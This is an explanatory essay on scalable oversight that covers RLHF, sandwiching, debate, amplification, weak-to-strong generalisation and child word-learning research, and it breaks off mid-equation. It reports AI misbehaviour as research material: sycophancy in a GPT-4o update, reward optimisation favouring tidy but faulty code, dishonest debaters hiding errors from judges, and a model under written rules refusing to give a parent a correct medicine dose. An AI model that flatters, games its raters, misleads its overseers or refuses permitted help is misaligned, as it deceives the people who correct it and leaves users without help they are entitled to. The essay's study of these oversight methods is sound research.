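# Which human cognitive advantages scalable oversight can rely on, and for how long

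## What is scalable oversight, and what would count as a human advantage?

Scalable oversight means methods for judging and correcting AI behaviour on tasks that people cannot reliably evaluate unaided. Some researchers prefer to call it amplified oversight, and *Human-AI Complementarity*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes the aim as using AI to amplify people's ability to oversee systems that may surpass them in particular domains. The overseer is the person, alone or with AI help, whose judgement developers use to train, check or correct a model. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) say such supervision should keep working after models reach broadly human-level performance, even when a model knows things its overseers do not or acts to mislead them.

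Any method of this kind still relies on a person to do something well. They may have to notice a false step, learn a new kind of case from a few examples, work out why a system failed, or say what they wanted in the first place. How useful the method is depends on whether people can still do these things, and for how long.

### How human judgements enter training

Developers first train a language model on a large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The resulting model continues a passage without really answering a question. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives an untuned model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model outputs George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a gambling law and facts about the calendar.

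Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the classic way of turning this predictor into an assistant. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. Then people compare answers to the same prompt and say which is better, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r. In the usual formulation, the scores of two answers a and b fix how often a rater should prefer a:

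P(rater prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))

In the last step the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty holds the model near its starting point, and a number β sets the strength of the penalty. As Lambert shows, the ideal result of this process has a simple form:

probability after training ∝ probability before training × e^(r/β)

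By this stage the reward model has replaced the raters. Lambert calls its score a proxy at best. Training too hard against that score, known as over-optimisation, produces repeated text, sudden changes of language, or mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in a badly wrong answer.

RLHF is now one part of a longer process. In domains such as mathematics, developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program rather than a human rater checks the answer. Human preferences matter most for qualities that are hard to quantify. People also choose which rewards to use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the things its staff weigh in that choice.

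### Why the signal weakens

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gives an example in *Cognitive Science*, part of its research agenda. A model writes code for human judges who cannot tell, just by reading it, whether or how it will run.

Suppose the model offers two programs that sort a company's invoices by due date. One is clumsy but works, while the other is tidy, has helpful comments, and silently drops every invoice that lacks a date. A rater who could run both on real files would pick the clumsy one, but a rater who can only read them may well pick the tidy one. If raters choose the faulty program in 60 of every 100 such pairs, the reward model that best fits their choices scores it higher by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.4. If β is 0.1 and the model began by writing both kinds equally often, then at the optimum of training it writes about 58 faulty programs for every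 working one. The numbers are invented and real training stops short of the optimum, but optimisation can turn a modest bias in the raters into something the model does almost every time.

The same arithmetic helps when raters are right 60 times in 100, which is one reason fallible people could train useful models. It stops helping when they are right less than half the time on the cases that matter. As models improve, their programs get longer and their mistakes get rarer and harder to spot, so raters learn less from a quick reading. Running the code solves part of this problem, but tests can't show whether the company needed the program, and there are no test suites for medical advice or research arguments.

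OpenAI ran into a milder version in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Trials with a small share of users had looked good, but some expert testers had reported that the behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the clicks. Its early assessment is that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

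### Sandwiching

Oversight of superhuman systems is hard to study because researchers can't tell whether it worked if nobody can mark the systems' answers. In 2021, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task on which the model is more capable than an ordinary person but less capable than an expert. Non-experts then try to get reliable performance out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts mark the result only at the end.

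Bowman and colleagues illustrate the design with medicine. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, but also much outdated research and uninformed social media writing. A group of people with no medical training would try to get the model to give only sound advice, without consulting a doctor or the literature. They might ask the same question in many ways and accept only consistent, well-supported answers. Clinicians would then judge whether they had succeeded. If a technique fails, the researchers revise it and try again, hoping to find one that will work on the first try when there are no experts to catch mistakes.

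In the first, simpler experiment of this type, participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable assistant, and existing answer keys took the place of experts. One group worked on MMLU, a set of specialised exam questions. The other worked on QuALITY, which asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words. They had five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story.

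| Share of correct answers | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 reasoned attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, votes pooled | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On the reading task, unaided participants did clearly worse than the model, yet adding them raised accuracy by about ten points over the model's best result. This is a real gain, but each group had only four participants in the final analysis, because the researchers dropped one person from each who did better alone than the model. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which the overseer of a superhuman system would not. They were also sometimes confidently wrong. When their pooled vote reached its maximum confidence of 99%, it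 was right 88% of the time on the stories and 81% on the exam questions. The model dates from 2022, so the scores are weak evidence of today's gap between people and machines, though the design remains more relevant.

### Four meanings of "human advantage"

People who disagree about whether humans still have an advantage over AI often mean different things by "advantage". The simplest kind is a lead, which means that people do a given task better than the model does. For example, the exam participant whom Bowman and colleagues dropped answered 84% of questions correctly without help, while the model's best score was 66%. A lead makes oversight fairly easy, but a better model can eliminate it.

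Complementarity means the person and the model err on different items, so a good combination of their judgements beats either alone. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and a person gets 60. If the person is right on 15 of the model's 30 mistakes, someone who always knew which of them to believe would score 85. If the person is wrong on all 30, the same chooser would score only 70. The person scores 60 in both cases, so average scores don't show whether the person can add anything. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found complementarity on safety-related tasks, where people scored 62.5%, the model 65.3% and a perfect choice between them 78.0%. To achieve that gain, an overseer must also know whom to believe. In the invented example, an overseer who always overruled the model would lower the score from 70 to 60.

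People with checking ability can tell a right answer from a wrong one, which adds something even when they could not have produced the right answer themselves. Participants in the reading experiment could not read a whole story in five minutes, but they could ask the model for a quotation that supported its answer and search the text for it. Their notes suggest that such checks were useful, though the experiment did not measure how much of the gain came from them. Participants also noted that the model was less helpful on questions of interpretation, such as what a story's message was, where it tended to invent things or rely on weak evidence.

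An overseer who is worse than the model on average can still be useful if they catch errors the model misses or can check work they could not have written.

Authority is different because it does not depend on skill. People have it because their considered judgements are what oversight is meant to track. A patient might have to choose between a treatment that offers more years of life and one that would let them go on working. A model may predict the outcome of each treatment far better than the patient can, but which outcome is better for the patient still depends on what they care about after thinking it over. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, define alignment as the task of making AI systems reliably do what humans want. On that definition, people keep this authority however capable the systems become.

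The word "considered" matters because a thumbs-up in the middle of a flattering conversation is evidence of what someone liked at that moment, and they might reject the same answer on reflection. Having authority also doesn't let people see whether a system has respected it. The patient can know exactly what they want and still be unable to tell whether the model's recommendation serves it.

### What gets in the way, and what an overseer has to learn

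Given how much rests on these judgements, one might expect a large science of them. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, a 2026 paper from AISI and its collaborators, argue that their cognitive and social properties remain "strikingly under-examined", although human judgements enter at every stage, from curating data to supervising agents at work. They name five bottlenecks in human supervision:

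- Biased and context-sensitive judgement. An irrelevant extra option can change which of two others people prefer, and a number seen earlier can skew a later estimate.
- Plural and contested values. People and cultures differ in what they want, and what they want changes over time.
- Limited attention and throughput. An auditor who reads a stream of nearly harmless records will struggle to stay alert for the rare bad one.
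- Limited counterfactual reasoning. To judge an agent that cancelled a payment, the overseer has to work out what would have happened if it had not.
- Expertise-limited verification. This is the trouble with the rater and the code.

More expertise would not remove all of these. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much one experiment bears on whether a future model is scheming (secretly working against its developers). Even experts are likely to disagree on such questions. The complaint about neglect also seems fair, since AISI still lists as open questions whether raters do better with more time to reflect and whether developers should give more weight to confident raters.

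The five bottlenecks describe what people find hard, but oversight also draws on two kinds of learning that people have traditionally been good at. Few-shot learning is learning a new concept or task from a handful of examples. Causal learning is working out what causes what, by observing or intervening. An overseer needs both because a new kind of failure tends to show up first as a few odd cases with no known cause.

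OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a harmless example. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began looking into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in its answers asked colleagues to include those words in the investigation. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. The increase did not look alarming, and OpenAI began searching seriously for a cause only when a later model, GPT-5.4, used the words even more.

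The first clue was that the "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. That was far too uneven for a general trend picked up from the internet. Staff then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward signal for the Nerdy style favoured the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they examined. Goblins also appeared without the Nerdy setting. Over the course of training, the creature words had become more common at nearly the same relative rate with and without it, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy responses to the others.

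People noticed the pattern from a few cases and decided what to compare, but an AI system helped make the comparisons, so the episode doesn't prove that humans are better at either kind of learning. The causal explanation is plausible but rests on comparisons, since OpenAI describes no training run in which only that one signal changed. The team found the cause only after GPT-5.5 had started training, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to reduce its mentions of goblins.

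## Which human abilities do the main oversight schemes assume?

In the goblin investigation, people noticed something odd and an AI system did much of the comparing. Designers of oversight schemes divide the work similarly, but on purpose. They give machines the parts that people do badly and leave people a smaller job that they expect people to do well. Some designers state which abilities that job requires. For other schemes, one can identify the required abilities only by asking what would go wrong without them.

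### Recursive reward modelling

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, start from a reward model trained on human feedback and ask what to do when people can no longer judge the results. The work may be too technical, like machine code, or its effects may take years to appear, like those of a new gene in an ecosystem. They propose to build up help in stages:

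1. People train a first agent, A1, on a task that they can judge unaided.
2. A1 helps them judge a second agent, A2, on a harder task. It might summarise A2's work, look up facts or solve a small problem that the person hands over.
3. People train A2 on these assisted judgements, then use A2 to help them judge A3, and so on.

One of their examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. A person would need days to read each draft, so helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop. Each helper's task is easier than writing a novel, and people can train the helpers with ordinary feedback.

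The scheme explicitly assumes that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues compare this with a computer science problem in which finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take a very long time, but checking a proposed trip is quick. They note that the assumption fails when the answer is only "yes" or "no", because anyone who can reliably mark the answer could have answered the question. They argue that the advantage returns if the person also asks for an explanation, because explanations are usually easier to check than to write.

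Recursive reward modeling fails when judging a result is as hard as producing it. A helper agent, A1, must have a simpler task than A2, the agent it helps people judge. Otherwise people would need a trustworthy A2 before they could train A2. People must also think of everything worth judging. If the helpers check a novel's plot, grammar and prose but nobody checks for plagiarism, A2 may learn to copy. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could list things to check while another looks for omissions. They leave open whether small mistakes in training A1 grow into larger ones in A2.

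Their other example is an agent that writes research papers. They think people could judge its work because peer reviewers routinely judge papers. That seems optimistic for work such as the scheming experiments mentioned earlier, where even experts are likely to disagree about what a result means.

### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification gives people the job of organising the work. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a loop between a human expert, H, and a model, X:

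1. H takes a question and writes a smaller one whose answer would help.
2. A copy of X answers the smaller question. H asks more of them, then combines the replies into an answer to the original question.
3. X trains on the original question and the final answer, so that it learns to do alone what H and several copies of X did together.
4. H starts again with the improved X and can now manage harder questions.

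At first the model being trained, X, answers at random, and the human, H, does all the useful work. X then learns the simple answers, H uses them to build slightly better ones, and X learns these in turn. To save human time, a second model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines replies.

Suppose a city has to choose between two designs for its public transport. H could ask which is more useful, which costs more and what might go wrong with each. The first question splits into smaller ones about particular routes, groups of passengers and likely breakdowns. To combine the replies, H also has to decide how to weigh years of construction noise against shorter journeys afterwards. Christiano and colleagues say a human must take part for this reason. Nothing outside the process defines a good answer, so X can learn what people want only from how H combines the replies.

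The main assumption is that a person can coordinate several copies of the model being trained so that they do better than one copy. The model can still learn from ten copies that do only 10% better than one, but training stalls if they do no better. Christiano and colleagues find the assumption plausible because human organisations often outperform individuals, despite office politics, which copies of a model would not have.

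Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five computational puzzles. In one, the model saw how a shuffle rearranges 64 items and had to say where an item would end up after many repeats. To find its place after 40 shuffles, one can ask where it is after 20, then ask where 20 more shuffles would move an item from that position. The model learned all five puzzles almost as fast as a model trained on correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the procedure that split up the problems, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples. However, that procedure was a hand-written program, so the experiment shows that the training loop can work but, as they say, doesn't test whether people can split up interesting real problems.

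### AI critiques

People can often recognise a mistake they would never have found themselves. In a critique scheme, one model writes an answer, another looks for a flaw in it, and a person decides whether the flaw is real. Based on that decision, training rewards the critic for finding real flaws and the first model for writing answers in which the critic finds none. In the invoice program from the previous section, a critic could point to the line that drops undated invoices. The person could then test the program on a single undated invoice without understanding the rest of the code.

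Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, place this one step above ordinary human feedback. If H(q, x, y) is the person's verdict on question q after seeing answer x and objection y, then x should pass only if

H(q, x, y) = 1 for every objection y

The person no longer has to search through the objections, since the critic should bring the strongest one. They still have to tell real flaws from invented ones, because accepting invented flaws will train the critic to invent them. They also need some reason to think the critic would have found a flaw if there were one. Both requirements are inferences from how the scheme works. Irving and colleagues make the related point that an alleged flaw may itself be too hard to judge. Whoever gave the answer should then be able to reply, and the critic to respond, which turns the exchange into a debate.

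### Debate

In its simplest form, a debate has five steps:

1. Two models, often copies of the same one, receive a question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who said the most useful true things.
5. The winner's gain is the loser's loss, and both models train to win.

Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call its central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat whether this is true as an empirical question whose answer may depend on the setting.

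They use counting prime numbers to show how a short exchange can settle a long calculation. In a small version, Alice is asked how many primes there are from 1 to 100 and says 26, when the answer is 25. Whenever Bob disputes her count for a range, she has to split the range in two and give a count for each part, and the two must add up to her count for the whole range.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she splits it | What Bob disputes |
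|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 6 in 51–75, 5 in 76–100 | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 2 in 76–88, 3 in 89–100 | 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 1 in 89–94, 2 in 95–100 | 95–100 |
| 95–100 | 2 | 2 in 95–97, 0 in 98–100 | 95–97 |
| 95–97 | 2 | 1 in 95, 1 in 96–97 | 95 |

Alice now has to defend the claim that 95 is prime. The judge divides 95 by 5, gets 19 and declares Bob the winner. The judge has done six small additions and one division without counting the primes. For a range up to a billion billion, the same method would take about 60 splits. If Alice had answered 25 and split honestly, Bob would have had no false claim to challenge.

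Disputes in ordinary language can also end in a single fact that a person can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a model submits a large change to a company's software. A second model claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step, and the second disputes only the step that calls a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company's live system runs a different version from the one documented. A person can look up the version number without reading the rest of the code.

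In theory, debate greatly increases the range of problems a judge can solve. Irving and colleagues replace the judge with an algorithm whose running time grows only as a power of the question's length. Without help, this judge can solve the problems in the class P. If it checks one proposed solution, it can solve those in NP. With many rounds of perfect debate, it can solve those in PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve in a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof requires debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy for human judges.

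They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that could see only six pixels of each image. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to a particular false digit in advance. The experiment involved no people, so it didn't test whether they would make good judges.

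Debate requires less of people than amplification in one respect, because the person only has to recognise a weak point after the opposing debater has found it. In amplification, as Christiano and colleagues designed it, a person (or a model imitating one) has to come up with useful subquestions. Irving and colleagues note that amplification could gain the same benefit if a model learned to ask the questions that best expose inconsistent answers.

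### When nobody can find the flaw

Bob won the debate about primes because he could count them himself and always knew which half was wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics problems, with people as both debaters and judges. It reports that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew had a fatal error, but neither could locate the error. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

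They illustrate it with RSA-2048, an enormous number set as a factoring challenge. A quick test shows that it is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to know which. Splitting the ranges further doesn't help. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the honest debater's proof must contain an error somewhere.

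Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to fool judges, because the two arguments look so different. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. To build one, the dishonest debater picks a reasonable-sounding subclaim that is about as likely to be true as false if their answer is wrong. They argue for the subclaim and argue that it supports their answer, then defend each of these two claims in the same way. In Barnes and Christiano's formal logic version, exactly one of the final claims is false, and it is equally likely to be any of them. After ten rounds of doubling there would be 1,024 claims, and a judge who checked one at random would have about a one in a thousand chance of finding the false one.

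Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in an obfuscated one. When one debater says an error is unlikely and the other says there must be one somewhere, the judge has little evidence for deciding who is right. In some of the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a single small claim, which they think is probably too much to expect of a judge.

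Better judges would not solve this, because even a judge who never misjudged a step would face the same choice. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can support a long argument only if the argument is small enough to search for errors or still holds when a few of its steps are wrong. They think many important decisions have no such argument to support them. An expert may be rightly confident because of long experience with similar cases, but unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson can check. A comment on their post extends the problem to amplification, where a person might split a question into parts the model can't answer and get a wrong result that looks right.

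### Prover-estimator debate

One response is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) as taking this approach. An honest debater with limited computing power can then always win, but a model that wrote software, for example, would have to document every piece of it well enough to answer any plausible objection in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, points out that the human-readable argument may be far too long to produce even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

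Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the short debate and change what the second debater does. Alice, the prover, makes the argument. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find her mistake:

1. Alice gives an answer, and Bob states how likely it is to be right.
2. Alice splits the problem into subclaims, and Bob gives a probability for each.
3. Alice says whether Bob's earlier probability was too high, too low or about right. She gains if his new figures bear her out and loses if they point the other way.
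4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process until they reach something a person can judge directly.

In the last round the person's verdict, v, is 1 for true and 0 for false. If Bob's probability is p, Alice receives

reward = s × (v − p)

where s is +1 if she said that Bob was too low, −1 if she said he was too high and 0 if she accepted his figure. Suppose Bob said 0.9 and Alice called that too high. If the judge finds the claim false she gains 0.9, and if the judge finds it true she loses 0.1. Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

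Now suppose Alice hides one false claim among ten and neither debater knows which it is. Bob can give each claim a 10% chance of being false. The claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 0.1. If she hides the error again among ten smaller claims, he is off by about 0.01. She gets very little reward because she can't reliably say where he is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this in general with computing power not too far above Alice's, provided she splits each problem into only a few parts.

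The judge still answers one small question at the end, but no longer has to interpret the failure to find an error. If neither side can find one, Bob wins. Alice must therefore make an argument that holds up even when Bob is unsure about each part. In the software example, she would have to supply enough tests that together they make the code convincing, even if no single test does.

This also makes some true arguments fail. An honest Alice can count on winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts create only limited doubt about the whole. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε, so a lower ρ means a more stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. To overturn the majority, a quarter of those favourable studies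 would have to be wrong, which gives ρ = 4. By the same definition, a chain of 100 steps that must all be correct has ρ = 100.

The guaranteed reward also shrinks as debates get deeper. An honest prover's average reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. With ρ = 4 and a depth of five, that minimum is 1/4,096, which could be a weak training signal. Stability is needed only to get useful answers, since an honest Bob can still beat unstable false arguments. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. AISI listed a trial with human participants among its open problems and said that nobody had tested the protocol empirically.

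The theory also assumes a reliable human judge. It represents human judgement as an oracle, which correctly answers any question put to it, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still does this. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, the judge has to inspect at most log₂(s) + 3 bits of the debate, or about 23 bits for a million gates. Oversight would then take little human time, but a great deal would depend on the few bits the judge reads. UK AISI lists as an open problem how to stop a debater from steering the debate towards questions that people reliably get wrong.

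### What researchers would need to know about the judges

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell expect debate to correct good judges' biases and extend their reasoning, but say it could make poor judges' biases worse. They suspect that a threshold of ability separates the two cases, though they call this only an intuition and don't know which side of it people are on. Majority voting has a similar threshold. If eleven judges make independent mistakes, the majority is right about 75% of the time when each judge is right 60% of the time, but only about 25% of the time when each is right 40% of the time.

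They list seven things to find out:

- how well people judge debates with no training
- whether researchers can pick out good judges, ideally without already knowing the right answers
- whether someone who judges well in one field also does so in others
- whether training helps
- which kinds of question people answer reliably
- whether some styles of debate, such as calm statements of fact, are easier to judge
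- whether groups do better than individuals

The third matters most for systems that surpass people, because researchers can test judges only on questions with known answers and would then have to trust them on the rest. Irving and Askell take some hope from research on forecasting, where some amateurs beat many professionals for years and short training had lasting effects. They think there might be "superjudges" too.

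Ordinary judges may be unreliable. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion fits what one already thinks. They also imagine a debate over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. The debate ends in a single inference full of terms the judge has never seen. The judge might still be able to check the inference's logical form, but this needs to be tested.

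Irving and Askell propose studying debate with human debaters, one of whom has to lie. The debaters must know more than the judge, the false answer must be plausible, and the judge needs at least a few facts to check. The liar must also be good at lying, or the honest debater may win only because the liar lacked practice. In one informal trial about theoretical computer science, a lay judge who was present for the whole debate believed the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed. In a later debate on another topic, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them identified the honest side. Two informal debates are weak evidence, but the first shows that a judge can fail before the argument reaches its final claim.

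### Learning from weak labels

In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor labels examples and a stronger student model trains on those labels, with no argument involved. Developers hope the student will learn the intended task without copying the supervisor's mistakes. The subtitle of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) describes the aim as eliciting strong capabilities with weak supervision. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) calls the student's correction of errors in its labels pseudo-label correction.

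Suppose raters label programs as working or broken and are right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are random and a model already has a good idea of what working code looks like, using that idea may be the simplest way to fit the labels, and the model's accuracy could end up well above 80%. If the raters instead mistakenly pass every tidy program that drops undated invoices, the model can learn that pattern too, and it will do well on the labels by predicting what the raters will say.

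People therefore don't need to be better than the model, or even especially accurate, but their errors must be of a kind that the model won't learn. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a theoretical version of this with a weak model as supervisor. The supervisor must perform well on new cases and be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Training must also stop before the strong model fits the supervisor's labels too closely. For one class of problems, and under certain assumptions, the strong model outperforms the supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree.

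To apply these conditions to human supervisors is an inference, and the overconfident votes in the first sandwiching experiment give some reason for concern.

### AI feedback under written principles

In the last scheme, people write general principles instead of judging individual answers. A model uses these principles to criticise and revise answers or to choose the better of two. Its choices train a reward model, as human choices do in RLHF. *Constitutional AI* (2022) used a short list of principles to train a relatively harmless assistant without any human labels of harmful answers. One motive was speed, since developers can change the objective without collecting new labels.

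Having a model apply written rules assumes that people can say what they want and that the model will interpret their words as they meant them. It also seems to assume that someone will notice when a rule produces a bad result, though this is an inference. For example, a rule against dangerous medical advice might lead a model to withhold the correct dose of a common medicine from a worried parent. If people label cases one by one, a rater may see this answer and object. If a model applies the rule, it may mark the refusal as correct, and people will find out only if they look at the results. Anthropic's researchers had noticed a similar problem in their earlier assistant, which was trained on human feedback and tended to evade questions. Fixing this was one of their reasons for using written rules.

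### What each scheme needs from people

Recursive reward modelling, critiques and debate rely on an asymmetry in the task, so they don't require a human lead. Judging a result may be easier than producing it, recognising a flaw easier than finding it, or refuting a lie easier than defending it. A more capable model doesn't remove such an asymmetry by itself, but it may take on tasks that lack one. Weak-to-strong generalisation doesn't need a human lead either, but it depends on which errors the model learns. The last column sorts the assumptions by the four meanings of "human advantage" set out earlier, which the schemes' designers don't use.

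| Scheme | What people must be able to do | Stated or inferred | Kind of advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive reward modelling | Judge results they could not produce, and think of everything worth judging | Stated | Checking ability |
| Iterated amplification | Split a question and combine the answers | Stated | A lead on simple questions at first, possibly complementarity later; authority when weighing the parts |
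| AI critiques | Tell a real flaw from an invented one | Mostly inferred | Checking ability |
| Debate | Follow the dispute and decide the last small claim | Stated | Checking ability |
| Prover-estimator debate | Answer the final question correctly | Stated | Checking ability |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Give labels whose errors the model will not learn | Inferred from theory about weak models | None of the four in full; at most a weak checking ability |
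| AI feedback under written principles | State the rules, and notice when they misfire | First part stated, second inferred | Authority for the rules, checking ability for the misfires |

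## How do children learn a concept from a handful of examples?

Several oversight schemes rely on a person to notice an unfamiliar kind of mistake and work out from a few cases what they have in common. Psychologists have studied this ability mostly in young children who are learning words. When an adult points at a Dalmatian called Max and says "dog", the word could mean Max, Dalmatians, dogs, animals, spotted things or the front half of a dog. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) point out in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* that even two- and three-year-olds are remarkably good at working out roughly what such words cover, and that they rarely need examples of what the words don't cover.

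### One hearing of a new word

Carey and Bartlett (1978), in *Acquiring a Single New Word*, gave 19 three-year-olds a single chance to learn the word "chromium" as a name for olive green. The children didn't know anyone was teaching them. While setting up for a snack, for example, a nursery teacher would point to two trays and ask for the chromium one, not the red one. A child could fetch the right tray without paying attention to the new word.

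A researcher tested the children seven to ten days later. About half had picked up something. Eight chose olive when asked to find the chromium one among nine colours. Eight understood a quiz about which words name colours, and four of them accepted "chromium" as a colour word but rejected "tearval", a made-up word they had not heard before. Carey and Bartlett call this quick, partial learning fast mapping. In the extended mapping that follows, a child slowly fills in the rest. Even after two more lessons ten weeks later, only one child had learned the word completely, and two treated it as another word for green.

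The evidence is weaker than the study's fame suggests. Six of 20 children who had never heard the word also picked olive, probably because it was an odd colour. After one lesson, the trained children did not do significantly better than this group. *Remembering New Words*, a review, generously credits the experiment with first showing that children can learn and keep a word's meaning after a brief exposure.

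### Learning what to look for

By age three, children usually extend a new name to objects of the same shape, whatever their colour or material, a tendency called the shape bias. Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002), in *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, tried to teach this bias to 17-month-olds, who are too young to show it reliably.

Eight children learned four made-up names, such as "zup", over seven weekly play sessions. Each name applied to a pair of objects with the same shape but different sizes, colours and textures. The experimenter named each object at least ten times per session. She also showed the child an object with a different shape and said it was not a zup. Eight other children had no training.

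In the tests, a child saw a named object and had to find another with the same name. Of the three choices, one matched in shape, one in colour and one in texture, so a child who guessed would pick the shape match 33% of the time. Trained children picked it 88% of the time for names they had learned and 70% of the time for new names and objects, while untrained children stayed close to chance in both tests. The trained children had therefore learned something about names in general as well as the names they were taught. According to parents, the trained children learned about 41 new object names in eight weeks, compared with 14 for the untrained group. The two groups did not differ in how many other words they learned.

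Smith and colleagues tested whether the visits had simply encouraged parents to teach more words at home. They studied 24 more children in three groups. One group received the original training, one played with the same objects without hearing names, and one learned names for sets that shared a colour or a texture. Only the first group extended new names by shape, and its members learned object names faster than the others. The parents in all three groups made the same visits, so encouragement alone is unlikely to explain the difference. However, groups of eight are very small, and real categories are much less tidy than these toys.

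### From one example to three

Xu and Tenenbaum tested how a learner's guess about a new word's meaning changes with more examples. They introduced a puppet, Mr. Frog, who spoke another language and wanted help finding his "feps". Participants saw one fep or three, then looked for others among 24 objects. Twenty-two adults saw photographs, and two groups of 36 three- and four-year-olds saw toys. For the second group of children, the experimenter named the single example three times, so that children heard the word equally often in both conditions.

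The table shows how often adults and the second group of children accepted other objects as feps. The figures are averaged across animals, vegetables and vehicles, and dogs are used as the example.

| Examples of a fep | Adults: other kinds of dog | Adults: other animals | Children: other kinds of dog | Children: other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Dalmatian | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three Dalmatians | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
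| Three different dogs | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three different animals | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

The first group of children, who had to search through all 24 toys themselves, gave noisier answers. Seeing three different dogs as examples raised their choices of other dogs only from 31% to 47%, which was not a significant change.

The second row is the puzzling one because two more Dalmatians don't rule out the meaning "dog". A learner who only eliminated disproved meanings would have no reason to narrow the guess.

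### The size principle

Xu and Tenenbaum explain the narrowing with Bayes' rule. A learner starts with a prior for each possible meaning h, which is how plausible that meaning seems before any examples. The learner then multiplies it by the likelihood, which is how probable the examples X would be if h were right:

P(h given X) ∝ P(X given h) × P(h)

To get the likelihood, they assume that someone picks the examples at random from everything the word covers. For n examples that all fit h,

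P(X given h) = (1 / size of h)^n

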